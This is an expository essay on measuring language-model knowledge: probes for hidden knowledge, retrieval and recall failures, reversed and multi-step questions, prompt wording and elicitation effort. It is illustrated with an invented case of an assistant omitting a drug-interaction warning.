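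The better estimator therefore depends on what the estimate is for. A team checking whether a model could reveal how to make a weapon has good reason to prefer an estimate that errs high. In the medication case, an estimate that errs high would overstate how readily the assistant could recall the interaction, and could lead someone to accuse it of withholding the interaction when it had only failed to mention it.

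## Knowledge that is recognised or read from activations but not produced

Even an accurate retrieval probability can understate a model's knowledge, because producing an answer is harder than recognising it. To produce "severe bleeding", a model has to pick the phrase out of everything it could say, whereas to recognise it, the model only has to score it above the alternatives it is given. Similarly, people can immediately recognise a name they couldn't recall. An investigator who only draws samples would conclude that the model lacks a fact it can recognise but not produce.

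### Scoring a fact by ranking answers

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, base their measure of knowledge on recognition. They take a question, list plausible answers, and use the model to give each answer a score. Their measure, *K*, compares every correct answer with every incorrect one:

*K* = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer).

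If the question has several wordings, *K* is the average over them. The model has full knowledge of the fact when *K* = 1, which means every correct answer scores higher than every incorrect one. Random scores would give a *K* of about 0.5.

Suppose the investigator asks the assistant which of the man's other medicines is dangerous to take with drug B. Two of the candidate answers are correct, "drug A" and drug A's brand name, and three are wrong, which makes six pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. The table shows invented scores for the answers under three scoring methods.

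| Candidate answer | Correct? | Answer probability | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | Yes | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.45 |
| Drug A's brand name | Yes | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Drug C | No | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Drug D | No | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Drug E | No | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Pairs in the right order | | 3 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| *K* | | 0.50 | 0.83 | 1 |

The *answer probability* is the chance that the model produces exactly that answer. Here the most probable answer is "drug C". For *P(True)*, the investigator shows the model the question with a proposed answer, asks whether the answer is correct, and records the probability of "True". Both are *external* scores, because they use only the model's output probabilities. The probe gives an *internal* score, because it uses the activations. It puts all six pairs in the right order. *K* depends only on that order, so it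 isn't lowered by the probe giving every answer less than a 50% chance of being correct.

Gekhman and colleagues say that a model has *hidden knowledge* of a set of facts if some internal score gives a higher average *K* than every external score, by a margin too large to be chance. In the example, the probe's *K* is 20% higher than that of P(True), the better external score.

### How researchers train a probe

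The probe in Gekhman and colleagues' study is a very simple classifier. It multiplies each number in the model's activations by its own weight, adds the results, and converts the total into a probability that the answer is correct. For activations *h*, weights *w* and a constant *b*, that probability is 1/(1 + e^−(*w·h* + *b*)). Training adjusts only *w* and *b*, not the language model.

To train the probe, Gekhman and colleagues collected 2,000 questions that the model answered correctly under greedy decoding. They paired each correct answer with a wrong one sampled at a temperature of 2. They then ran each question through the model with each answer, recorded the activations, and fitted the probe's weights to best separate right answers from wrong ones. They repeated this for every layer and kept the layer that did best on a separate set of about 200 questions.

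They chose questions that the model could already answer so that the probe wouldn't learn to tell familiar questions from unfamiliar ones. It might have learned this distinction if the right answers had come from questions the model could answer and the wrong ones from questions it couldn't, but the distinction doesn't help in choosing between two answers to the same question.

### Right answers that never appeared in 1,000 samples

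Gekhman and colleagues tested three open models, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, on about 1,700 questions. The questions asked who a person married, which company made a product, which record label represented a musician, or who wrote a book, so the answers were hard to guess. For each question they collected one greedy answer and 1,000 sampled ones, and another language model graded them. If the reference answer was not among the samples, they added it by hand.

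The probe gave a higher average *K* than any external score for all three models and all four kinds of question. The relative gap averaged 40% but ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. P(True) was always the best of the external scores, so these models could often verify an answer they were unlikely to produce.

In 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never generated it. An investigator who relied on sampling alone would have concluded that the model didn't know these facts.

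One example is the question "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and never produced "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 samples. Two correct answers and four wrong ones made eight pairs. Answer probability ranked three of them correctly (*K* = 3/8), P(True) ranked five (*K* = 5/8), and the probe ranked all eight, although its score for "Volvo Buses" was only 0.465.

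The 9% are hard to explain if the probe learned only to give high scores to answers that the model is likely to give, because it would then have given some of its lowest scores to answers that never came up. The probe helped only modestly in a practical test. Greedy decoding answered 21.2% of the questions correctly, and picking the sampled answer with the highest probe score raised this to 23.7%. When the right answer was always on the list, the figure reached 32.0%, so a wrong answer still got the highest score about two times in three.

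Gekhman and colleagues define full knowledge over all wordings of a question, but they used only one wording of each, so "full knowledge" in their results means full knowledge under that wording. A single grading error can also move a fact into or out of this category.

### How much the output probabilities reveal

Some knowledge that a model doesn't output can be found without a probe, by looking at the tokens it ranked just below the one it chose. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2024) did this in *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* In their example, a model gives Seattle as the capital of Washington state but also assigns a high probability to the correct answer, Olympia. On questions from DBpedia, a database drawn from Wikipedia, Llama-3-8B ranked the right answer first only 17.2% of the time but had it among its top five tokens 57.9% of the time.

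The second figure is probably too high. Tao and colleagues counted a token as a match if it shared three consecutive characters with the answer, so "and" would match "Switzerland". Their prompt allowed the reply "unsure", and they also tried to recover some of the suppressed answers by blocking it. On questions about the most popular DBpedia entries, this raised accuracy from 9.8% to 13.6% for Llama-3-8B and from 11.2% to 23.0% for Llama-3-70B.

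Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, argue that most of what researchers call hidden knowledge is already present in the output probabilities. They gave Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, 1,200 logic problems and asked whether a conclusion followed from the premises. The model answered "yes" every time and was right half the time, because half the conclusions were valid. But it leaned towards "yes" more strongly when the conclusion was valid. The strength of the "yes" ranked a random valid conclusion above a random invalid one with a probability of 0.887 (the *AUC*). A probe scored 0.964. The model could mostly tell the two kinds of problem apart, but its answers were useless because its cut-off for saying "yes" was too low. Raising the cut-off increased its accuracy from 50% to 81%.

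A misplaced cut-off cannot explain the gap in Gekhman and colleagues' study, because *K* compares ranks and ignores cut-offs. The more relevant finding is that the probe added little once Villuri and colleagues had ranked the problems by the model's own output. Its advantage was 0.076 for the 0.6B model and only 0.008 for an 8B model from the same family. The problems were artificial logic problems with yes-or-no answers, so the result may not apply to recalling a fact such as who made a bus.

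Evidence about larger models is indirect, since Gekhman and colleagues could not afford to test models above 9 billion parameters. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) studied commercial models through their outputs, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. Given the source text preceding a fact, GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro could reproduce 95% to 98% of the facts. Yet they could not reliably recall 25% to 33% when asked directly without *thinking*, the intermediate text a model may generate before its answer. The models were also better at recognising answers to reversed questions in multiple-choice tests than at producing them.

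Calderon and colleagues suggest that some apparently hidden knowledge consists of facts a model can produce in the right context. If so, Gemma might name Volvo Buses after a paragraph about the history of Swedish coaches. A high *K* is therefore a good reason to look for a more favourable prompt, but the fact does not meet the test for being encoded until the model reproduces it.

### Whose knowledge a probe reads

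Suppose the investigator trains a probe on thousands of drug combinations and it flags drugs A and B. The probe may have learned some pharmacology from its training labels, so the result would be little evidence of what the assistant knows. Keeping the tested facts out of the training set guards against this. Gekhman and colleagues removed every training question that also appeared in the test. For questions about marriages, they also ensured that nobody named in a training question was the answer to a test question.

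Another safeguard is to shuffle the labels and train the probe again. If it still does well on the shuffled examples, it is flexible enough to memorise arbitrary labels, and its original success is weak evidence of what the model knows. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026), which probes models for knowledge of whether one thing causes another, uses this control. It also keeps each question and its reversed version on the same side of the split between training and test data, so that training on one version cannot help the probe classify the other at test time.

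A probe can also succeed by using clues unrelated to the fact. When Villuri and colleagues removed the premises from their logic problems, a probe could still tell valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.817, compared with 0.962 when the premises were included. Many of the false conclusions were less plausible sentences. In another test, where models wrote their own conclusions, ten visible features of the text, such as its length, predicted correctness at least as well as a probe on the activations. When the models failed, they tended to write fragments, which are easy to spot from the text alone.

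In the medication case, drug A is an obvious clue of this kind. Blood thinners such as drug A interact with many medicines, so a probe might flag any list that contains drug A. To check this, the investigator could replace drug B with the harmless antibiotic from the sampling control. If the probe still flags an interaction, it is responding to drug A alone.

Even a signal that comes from a model's activations may not be specific to that model. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly. Probes trained on another model's activations usually did about as well as probes trained on the model's own, probably because models tend to fail on the same questions. When the comparison included only questions that one model got right and the other got wrong, probes on the model's own activations did about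 5% better on factual questions and no better in mathematics. They found the same overall pattern with a 32B model.

*K* avoids part of this problem because a question's difficulty is the same for all its candidate answers, so difficulty cannot help a probe rank them. But Gekhman and colleagues compared their probe with output scores, not with a probe on another model, so it is unclear how much of the ranking a probe on another model could have reproduced.

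Which statements a probe classifies as true also depends on its training labels. In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) retrained probes on 21 models after labelling made-up statements as true, including "Alumil is indicated for the treatment of reticers." The retrained probes no longer classified some true statements as true, although the language models had not changed. A truth probe may also detect something other than truth. According to *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025), activations mainly reflect whether a model is recalling stored associations, and false answers based on a strong association can look almost the same inside the model as correct ones.

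### Whether the model uses what a probe can read

Information can be present in the activations without affecting the output. To test whether it has an effect, researchers find the direction in the activations that a probe relies on, remove it while the model is running, and see whether the output changes.

*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) reports that a probe distinguished true premises from false ones in the model Minerva-7B with an accuracy of 0.77. The researchers then removed the probe's direction on 25 prompts where the model suppressed the true answer. This restored the true answer on none of them and changed the output on only three, no more than an unrelated control did. Removing a different direction, associated with the false answer, restored the true answer on 11 of the prompts.

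A probe's weights do not show which parts of the activations affect the model's behaviour. Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, split a truth probe into simpler features and removed different groups of them. The features that lined up best with the probe were not necessarily the ones that drove the model's behaviour.

Some information affects the output but is still hard to use. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) studied errors on medical questions. Erasing the direction that a probe had found lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points, so the model made some use of it. But pushing the activations along a fixed direction did not correct the errors, possibly because models store many features in overlapping directions, so changing one disturbs others.

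Suppose a probe detects the interaction in the activations behind all 100 of the assistant's timetables, but only four timetables include a warning. Suppose the investigator then erases the probe's direction, collects another 100 timetables, and finds no warnings. This would suggest that the information contributed to the original four warnings, but the investigator would need more timetables. Even if erasing the direction had no effect, four warnings spread at random over the 200 timetables would all fall in the first 100 about 6% of the time. If warnings instead continued at the same rate after the erasure, the assistant might still be using the information, because the activations could contain another copy that the probe did not rely on.

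This matters for the probe clause in Google DeepMind's definition of knowledge, because a successful probe shows only that someone with access to the activations could have predicted the interaction. Showing that the interaction affected the timetable requires an intervention.

### Probes and unfamiliar wording

A probe that works on textbook sentences may fail on sentences as people actually write them. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, tested ten models with true and false statements that they had altered by adding typos, changing the word order or translating them into French and Spanish. On the original statements from one simple set, probes on Llama 3.1 8B separated true from false with an AUC of at least 0.96. The separation weakened as the wording became less like ordinary text, and it did so at a similar rate for questions the model had answered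 correctly in a standard test.

Earlier researchers trained a probe on ordinary sentences and tested it on unusual ones, so a failure could have come from the probe. Haller and colleagues trained a new probe on each altered version of the sentences. With a new probe, negated statements were no harder to classify than the originals, which suggests that earlier failures on negation came from the probes. For most of the other changes, even a new probe did worse, and Haller and colleagues conclude that the model's representation of the facts is fragile. In one comparison, the largest model, Llama 3.1 70B, was the least robust. A different kind of probe might still find what theirs missed, so a failed reading is weaker evidence than a successful one that has passed the controls.

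The carer's message may have contained a misspelling or a brand name. If a probe detects the interaction in a well-formed sentence about drugs A and B, that does not show that the same information was present when the assistant read her list. To show that, the investigator would have to run the probe on the activations from the carer's message.

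## Prompt distance: how retrieval falls as the question departs from what was learned

Models often retrieve a fact less reliably when the prompt is less like the text they learned it from. The investigator asked, "What happens if someone takes drug A with drug B?" Drug references describe interactions in much the same way, so the assistant was probably trained on similar sentences, and it answered correctly 90 times in 100. Other people who need the same fact might ask differently. A patient might know only the brand names, and a doctor might start from the bleeding and ask which antibiotic to avoid.

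### Four kinds of distance

The table gives an example of each kind of prompt distance and a way to measure it.

| Kind of distance | Example in the medication case | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | The question uses brand names | Count the words it shares with the original text, and check that the meaning is the same |
| Direction | "Which antibiotic causes severe bleeding in people who take drug A?" | Compare the order of question and answer with their order in the original text |
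| Reasoning steps | "Can my father take drug B with the blood thinner that company X makes?" | Count the facts the model has to combine |
| Surrounding task | The carer requests a timetable for six medicines | Compare the retrieval probability in the task with that for a plain question |

A measure of rewording has to check meaning as well as shared words, because adding "not" changes one word and reverses the meaning. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) keeps a rewording only if its word overlap with the original question is below 80%, one language model judges that both versions ask for the same information, and another judges that each implies the other. Translation changes the wording more. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares two languages by dividing the number of facts a model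 gets right in both by the number it gets right in at least one.

A question's direction, forward or reversed, depends on the order in which the training text states the fact. Outsiders usually can't see that text, and it may state a common fact in both orders. The number of steps can also be misleading, because a model that has read the combined fact somewhere can answer a two-step question in one step.

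Researchers have no agreed measure that covers all four kinds, and it is hard to see what common unit could compare changed words with a reversal. The kinds also overlap. For example, using a brand name changes the wording and may also add a step, because the model has to connect the brand with drug A before it can recall the interaction.

In practice, researchers mostly measure how much a model's answers change, which depends on the model as well as on the prompts. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) lists a score for how much responses vary across equivalent prompts, and a benchmark that reports performance on the worst prompt. *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (2025) checks whether three wordings produce the same number, and whether accuracy changes when a question asks for the smaller of two things instead of the larger. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*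 (2026) reviews studies in which changing the examples in the prompt, or their order, changed the output even though the question stayed the same.

An investigator testing a single fact doesn't need a general measure and can ask about the fact in several ways. In an invented example with 100 attempts at each version, a model gives 90 right answers when the question uses the drugs' ordinary names, 75 when it uses brand names, 60 when it is reversed, and 40 when it is reversed and uses brand names. The fall from 90 to 40 comes entirely from the change in the question.

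### From "some" to "all"

The study of 2,150 Wikipedia facts by Calderon and colleagues, mentioned in the previous section, used a test of this kind, called WikiProfile. A language model wrote ten questions for each fact and checked them against web searches. Two of the ten recreate the conditions of learning. In one, the model being tested is given the original passage up to the answer and has to continue it. In the other, it is given the same passage followed by a question.

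Four more questions test whether the model knows a fact without being shown the passage. One such fact is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again. The direct question asks for the bassist, and the reversed question names him and asks for the band. Each is phrased in two ways, one close to Wikipedia's wording and one more conversational. The last four questions are multiple-choice versions of these.

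Calderon and colleagues put the questions to 13 models, with and without thinking, and collected eight responses to each at a temperature of 1. Another language model graded the responses, more than four million in all. The score for a question *q* is

*g*(*q*) = correct responses / (correct responses + incorrect responses),

which leaves out the few responses that were only partly right or impossible to grade. A fact counts as *encoded* if *g*(*q*) is above 0.5 for at least one of the two learning-like questions, and as *known* if *g*(*q*) is above 0.5 for all four of the others. One success is enough to show encoding, but the reasoning behind the stricter rule is that someone who knows a fact should be able to produce it however the question is put.

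Requiring good scores on all questions instead of some can reverse the verdict. In the medication case, the assistant scored 90%, 75%, 60% and 40% on the four questions. It passes if one good score is enough and fails if it needs four, although its average is 66%. If the investigator had left out the last question, it would have passed under both rules. An extra question can turn a pass into a fail under an "all" rule, or a fail into a pass under a "some" rule, but never the reverse, so whoever writes the questions has considerable influence over the result.

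Without thinking, GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 83% of the facts it encoded and both reversed questions for 74%, but it passed all four, as the stricter rule requires, for only about 65%. If success in one direction were independent of success in the other, the figure would be 61% (0.83 × 0.74), so the facts that GPT-5 missed in one direction were largely different from those it missed in the other.

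Sampling chance also makes an "all" rule undercount known facts. A fact with a true retrieval probability of 60% on all four questions meets the definition of known. But on each question, at least five of eight independent responses are right only 59% of the time, so the fact passes all four questions only about 12% of the time. Chance also makes the test overcount encoded facts. A fact with a true probability of 40% on both learning-like questions falls short of the definition of encoded, but passes at least one of them about 32% of the time. Some of the gap between encoded and known facts could therefore be noise, but probably not most of it, because Calderon and colleagues reached the same main conclusions with several other thresholds, including 0.99.

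### Five profiles

Combining the two tests gives five *knowledge profiles*. The table shows the share of facts in each profile for two of the strongest models in the study and for Gemma3-27B, a smaller open model.

| Profile | Encoded? | Known? | Gemini-3-Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Yes | Yes, without thinking | 72.2% | 61.6% | 36.2% |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | Only with thinking | 14.9% | 21.5% | 8.6% |
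| Recall failure | Yes | No | 10.9% | 12.2% | 31.6% |
| Encoding failure | No | No | 1.6% | 4.0% | 23.1% |
| Inference without encoding | No | Only with thinking | 0.3% | 0.8% | 0.5% |

In the last profile, the model may have worked out the answer from other facts, or the two learning-like questions may have failed to elicit a fact the model held.

GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro encoded nearly all the facts but failed to recall many of them directly. Calderon and colleagues report this share as 25–33% in one place and 26–34% in another. Their table supports the second range, since the facts recalled only with thinking and those not recalled at all add up to 25.8% for Gemini-3-Pro and 33.7% for GPT-5. Even with thinking, the models failed to recall 11% to 12% of the facts. Larger models do not necessarily have fewer recall failures. In the Gemma3 family, encoding failures fell from 85% at 1 billion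 parameters to 23% at 27 billion, while recall failures rose from 13% to 32%, partly because the smallest model had encoded too few facts to have many recall failures.

Thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that a model had encoded but could not recall directly, at least in models trained to think. It recovered at most 20% of the facts that the model had not encoded, which suggests that thinking mainly helps a model recall facts it has already encoded.

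Rare facts were much harder to recall than popular ones, but only slightly less likely to be encoded. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the most visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages with those from the least visited fifth. Gemini-3-Pro encoded 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the rare ones. It directly recalled 84.6% of the encoded popular facts and 63.3% of the encoded rare ones. Thinking narrowed this recall gap from 21 percentage points to 12.5.

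Page views are only a rough guide to how often a fact appears in training data. Liu and colleagues used OLMo-7B, whose training data is public, so they could count the documents that mention both halves of a fact, such as France and Paris. They found a correlation of 0.93 between the logarithm of that count and the probability of a right answer. A popular fact probably appears in many wordings and in both orders, so almost any question about it is close to something in the training data. If drug interactions behave the same way, an uncommon one may well be stored in the weights but hard to retrieve.

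That condition is very uncertain. WikiProfile covers fairly prominent facts from one encyclopedia, and a model can answer each question with a single fact. The study also infers encoding from behaviour. A passage of around a hundred words could help a model guess the missing ending, even though Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude easily guessed facts. The result for the smallest Gemma3 model is somewhat reassuring. It saw the same passages and encoded only 14% of the facts, so the passages did not reveal most answers, at least to a model that is weak at guessing.

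### Reversed questions

*The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong et al., 2023) provides the best-known evidence on direction. The study fine-tuned models on invented facts about invented people, such as that Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings, always with the name and description in the same order. When the description came first in training, the largest version of GPT-3 supplied the name from the description 96.7% of the time, but the description from the name only 0.1% of the time.

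When the name came first in training, the model never produced it from the description. It didn't even give the right name a higher probability than a random one, so ranking answers by probability wouldn't have revealed the fact either. Berglund and colleagues tried other model sizes, another model family and a larger dataset, but none of these helped. The failure affected only what the models had learned in training, since they could reverse a sentence given in the prompt.

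Berglund and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on real celebrities. It named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time. When they gave it the parents it had just named and asked for the famous child, it succeeded 33% of the time, even though one right answer in ten attempts counted as success. It could name Tom Cruise's mother, but it couldn't name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. This test is harder to interpret, because nobody outside OpenAI knows what GPT-4 was trained on, and OpenAI may have trained it to be cautious about private individuals. But older models without that kind of training showed the same pattern.

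One remedy is to train on each text twice, once forwards and once backwards, with names kept intact. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reports that this greatly improved performance on reversed questions.

The gap in WikiProfile is far smaller than the one for invented facts. GPT-5 scored 83% against 74%, and thinking reduced the gap from 9 points to 2. "Forward" in WikiProfile means the order in one Wikipedia article, and other pages in the training data may well state the same fact the other way round, whereas the invented facts appeared in only one order. The smaller gap therefore doesn't mean that newer models have overcome the reversal curse.

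More surprisingly, nine of the 13 models did better on reversed questions than on direct ones when they could pick from four options, and the other four did about equally well on both. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models hold the link in both directions and only have trouble producing the answer. I think a simpler explanation is possible, because a multiple-choice question puts the answer in the prompt. A model asked to pick Bobby Paterson's band from four names can recall each band's bassist, which is the forward direction, and choose the band that matches. The result shows that a model can use the fact when both names are in the prompt, but it leaves open whether the model could get from the bassist to the band without the options.

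The carer's list named both drug A and drug B. The assistant did not have to produce either name from memory, so a reversal can't explain the missing warning. It could explain why the same assistant fails when a doctor asks which antibiotic to avoid.

### Does wording matter?

Calderon and colleagues found no significant difference in pass rates between the phrasing close to Wikipedia's and the conversational one. They ran 104 tests, covering 13 models, with and without thinking, and four pairs of questions, and corrected for the number of tests. This correction is strict. If the tests treated the two sets of answers as independent samples, a single difference would have to reach about five percentage points to be significant.

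Faghih and colleagues' results seem at first to show the opposite. They took factual and mathematical questions, had a model reword each one several times, and collected one greedy answer per wording from 13 models. Human annotators checked about 1,250 of the rewordings and agreed that 92% to 98% asked exactly the same thing as the original. In the worst case, the answers to different wordings disagreed on 47% of the questions. For up to 23% of the questions, the answer to the original wording differed from the most common answer across all wordings.

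The two findings are compatible because one is about averages and the other about individual questions. Faghih and colleagues also found that average accuracy usually moved by 5 points or less. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, GPT-4.1 got 38.3% right in the original wording and 37.4% on average across the wordings. But for 30% of the questions, the grade depended on the wording. Some answers went from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, so the changes nearly cancelled out.

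Still, the disagreement figures overstate how often a model loses a fact. Answers to the factual questions were graded as right, wrong or not attempted, so a model that answers one wording wrongly and declines to answer another counts as disagreeing with itself. Qwen-3 1.7B, a small open model, got only about 1% of the SimpleQA questions right, but its grades disagreed on 47% of them. Nearly all of those disagreements must be between wrong answers and no answer. Greedy decoding also exaggerates the changes, since a shift in probability from 51% to 49% can replace a right answer with a wrong one.

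Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the sensitivity to prompt wording reported in earlier research came from rigid grading. They wrote 12 prompt templates and tested seven models. On one set of science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 0.28, when software scored the answer options by their probability. The standard deviation fell to 0.005 when another language model judged the written answers instead. Human graders also checked answers to 50 questions from each of six test sets. On 73% of the questions, a model's answers were either right under all 12 templates or wrong under all 12.

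Even with careful grading, the template made a difference on the remaining 27% of questions. SimpleQA was the most stable set, at 88%, but a model that is wrong under every template counts as perfectly stable. Faghih and colleagues found that the same model, GPT-4.1-mini, gets only about 16% of SimpleQA right. If its accuracy was similar in both studies, it got around eight of the 50 questions right, while six of the 50 varied with the template. Many of the facts it could produce at all may therefore have depended on the template. Hua and colleagues also changed only the instructions and the answer format, not the questions, so their prompts stayed closer together than those of Faghih and colleagues.

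On present evidence, rewording has little effect on how many facts a model gets right, but it does change which ones. Someone comparing two models can largely ignore this, but the investigator can't, because the case depends on one fact. Accuracy on that fact could quite possibly fall from 90% to 75% with brand names, even if the assistant's average over thousands of facts didn't change. Faghih and colleagues report two further figures that suit this purpose, the share of questions a model gets right in at least one wording and the share it gets right in every wording. These apply the "some" and "all" rules to wording alone. In some cases, a model could answer 30% more of the questions in at least one wording than in the original.

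### Facts in two steps

To answer "Who is Bob's mother's boss?", a model has to recall who Bob's mother is and then who her boss is. A model that gives both facts correctly when asked for each separately may still fail if it has to answer at once, because it must combine them internally instead of writing down the steps and recalling one fact at a time.

Tests of whether a model can combine two facts without writing out the intermediate step have to exclude shortcuts. If asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born, a model might answer "United States" without working out the year, because the country and the actress often appeared together in its training data. Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, leave out questions whose first and last items might have appeared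 together in training. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) instead uses fine-tuning to teach models invented facts. Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o failed to combine two invented facts, but could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one.

Newer models do better on real facts. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested models with questions such as which element has the atomic number equal to Nikola Tesla's age at death. Answering immediately, Gemini 3 Pro got 60% of the two-step questions and 34% of the three-step questions right. Claude Opus 4 got 31% and 7%. If every step had the same independent chance of success, Gemini's 60% on two steps would mean 77% per step (the square root of 0.6) and 46% on three steps, which is well above the 34% it scored. The three-step questions may have involved harder facts, or each extra step may make the others less reliable.

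Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, suggest why the second step fails. They trained a small model from scratch on invented entities and relations. It learned every fact but practised two-step questions on only some of them. It could then answer new two-step questions if it had practised using the second fact as a second step, even if it had seen the first fact only on its own. If it had seen the second fact only on its own, its accuracy stayed close to chance, although it could state both facts.

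The reason seems to lie in the order of the model's layers. In the example of Bob's mother, the lower layers work out "Ann", and the upper layers then have to find Ann's boss. But when the model learned about Ann's boss as a single fact, its lower layers learned to retrieve the fact, and its upper layers learned only to turn the result into output. The fact is therefore stored in layers that the calculation has already passed. When Zhang and colleagues changed the design so that the signal ran through the same layers twice, the model could use the fact on the second pass, and it did much better on the questions it had failed.

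This fits an earlier result from Johnston, Sanz and Belrose (2025). In *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, they measured how much models of different sizes could memorise, and concluded that a model has to learn each fact twice to answer two-step questions without writing out the steps. They used probes to look for the second copy but did not find it. According to *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025), models can learn to answer such questions if they have a lot of training data. They may also lose this ability. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) took a model that runs its layers in a loop and trained it to predict every token, as developers do with ordinary language models. Its accuracy on two-step questions rose and then fell, even though it could still recall both facts.

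Combining facts can be difficult even when a model doesn't have to remember them. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes tests in which the prompt stated three people's birth years and which other people were born in the same years. The model then had to give the birth year of one of those other people. Models with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, scored at most about 50%, compared with 33% for guessing, and most of that advantage disappeared when 500 tokens of unrelated text came first. These were research models without the further training that commercial assistants receive, so the result is weak evidence of how an assistant would do. But it shows that a wrong answer to a two-step question isn't necessarily a failure of recall.

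The investigator can separate the two problems by testing each step alone. Suppose the assistant matches the brand names to drugs A and B 98 times in 100 and, as before, describes the interaction 90 times in 100. If combining the facts caused no further errors, the assistant should answer the question with brand names correctly about 88% of the time (0.98 × 0.90). The invented figure for that question was 75%, so about 13 points of the fall would come from combining the facts or from the unfamiliar wording, and not from failing to recognise the brands.

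## Elicitation effort: what must be added before the fact comes out

An investigator can also leave the carer's request unchanged and add help until the warning appears. A fact is more available if the model needs less help to state it. To measure this, the investigator has to choose a target, such as a warning in at least 80 of 100 drafts.

The carer's request alone produced 4 warnings in 100 drafts. Suppose that 35 of 100 drafts include the warning when the investigator lets the assistant think before drafting, and 85 of 100 do when thinking is off but the request includes the instruction "check for interactions". (These figures are invented too.) The sampling intervals, about 26% to 45% and 77% to 91%, don't overlap with each other or with the interval for the original drafts. For a target of 80%, the elicitation effort is therefore the three-word instruction. Thinking would be enough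 for a target of 30%, and a target of 95% would require something more.

### Kinds of effort and their units

| Addition | Example in the medication case | Unit | Information it can give away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another attempt | Submit the same request again | Samples | None, unless someone who knows the answer picks the draft |
| Thinking | Let the assistant write notes before the timetable | Tokens | None from outside the model |
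| Hint | "Check for interactions" | Bits | Whatever the hint implies about the drugs |
| Worked examples in the prompt | Show the assistant other patients' timetables, with warnings | Examples | What a good answer looks like, and any facts in the examples |
| Fine-tuning | Train the model on such timetables | Training examples, bits or trained parameters | Anything in the training data |

The table starts with additions that leave the request and the model unchanged and ends with one that changes the model's weights. The additions aren't in order of compute, since ten thousand attempts take more than one hint, but compute can be used to compare them. Suppose a timetable takes 500 tokens and thinking adds 2,000. For a 95% chance of at least one warning, the investigator needs 74 drafts without thinking (37,000 tokens) or 7 with it (17,500 tokens). With the instruction, two drafts and about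 1,000 tokens are enough, but the token count doesn't include the information that the instruction gave the assistant.

The main difficulty with effort as a measure is that enough help teaches the fact instead of revealing it. If the investigator had added "drugs A and B together cause severe bleeding", nearly every draft would have included the warning, but so would drafts from a model whose training data never mentioned either drug. Success after help is evidence that a model held the fact only if the same help would have failed with a model that lacked it.

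### What thinking adds

Thinking passes this test more easily than a hint does, because everything in the model's notes comes from the model. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) measured how much thinking helps with simple facts. It tested Gemini-2.5-Flash, Gemini-2.5-Pro and the open model Qwen3-32B, whose thinking can be switched on or off without changing the weights. Each model answered 1,000 questions from a corrected version of SimpleQA and 1,000 template questions of the same four kinds as in the earlier study of hidden knowledge.

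They scored the models by *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of *k* sampled answers is right, averaged over the questions, for *k* up to 100. Thinking raised pass@k for every model on both sets of questions. The gain often grew with *k*, and in some cases, such as Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA, thinking nearly doubled the score.

The widening gap suggests that thinking makes likely answers likelier and also helps the model produce facts it would otherwise almost never produce. Suppose thinking raises a fact's retrieval probability from 10% to 50%. The difference is large on one attempt but negligible after 100, when both conditions have almost certainly produced the fact. Now suppose thinking raises another fact's probability from 0.01% to 5%. The difference is small on one attempt, but after 100 attempts the chance of at least one success is 1% without thinking and 99% with it. A gap that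 persists at high *k* must come largely from facts like the second one.

Gekhman and colleagues measure the effect as the percentage improvement in pass@k, averaged over *k* from 1 to 100 and weighted by *k*. About three quarters of the weight falls on values above 50, so the measure describes what a model could produce with many attempts, not what a user gets from one. By this measure, the weaker models gained more from thinking.

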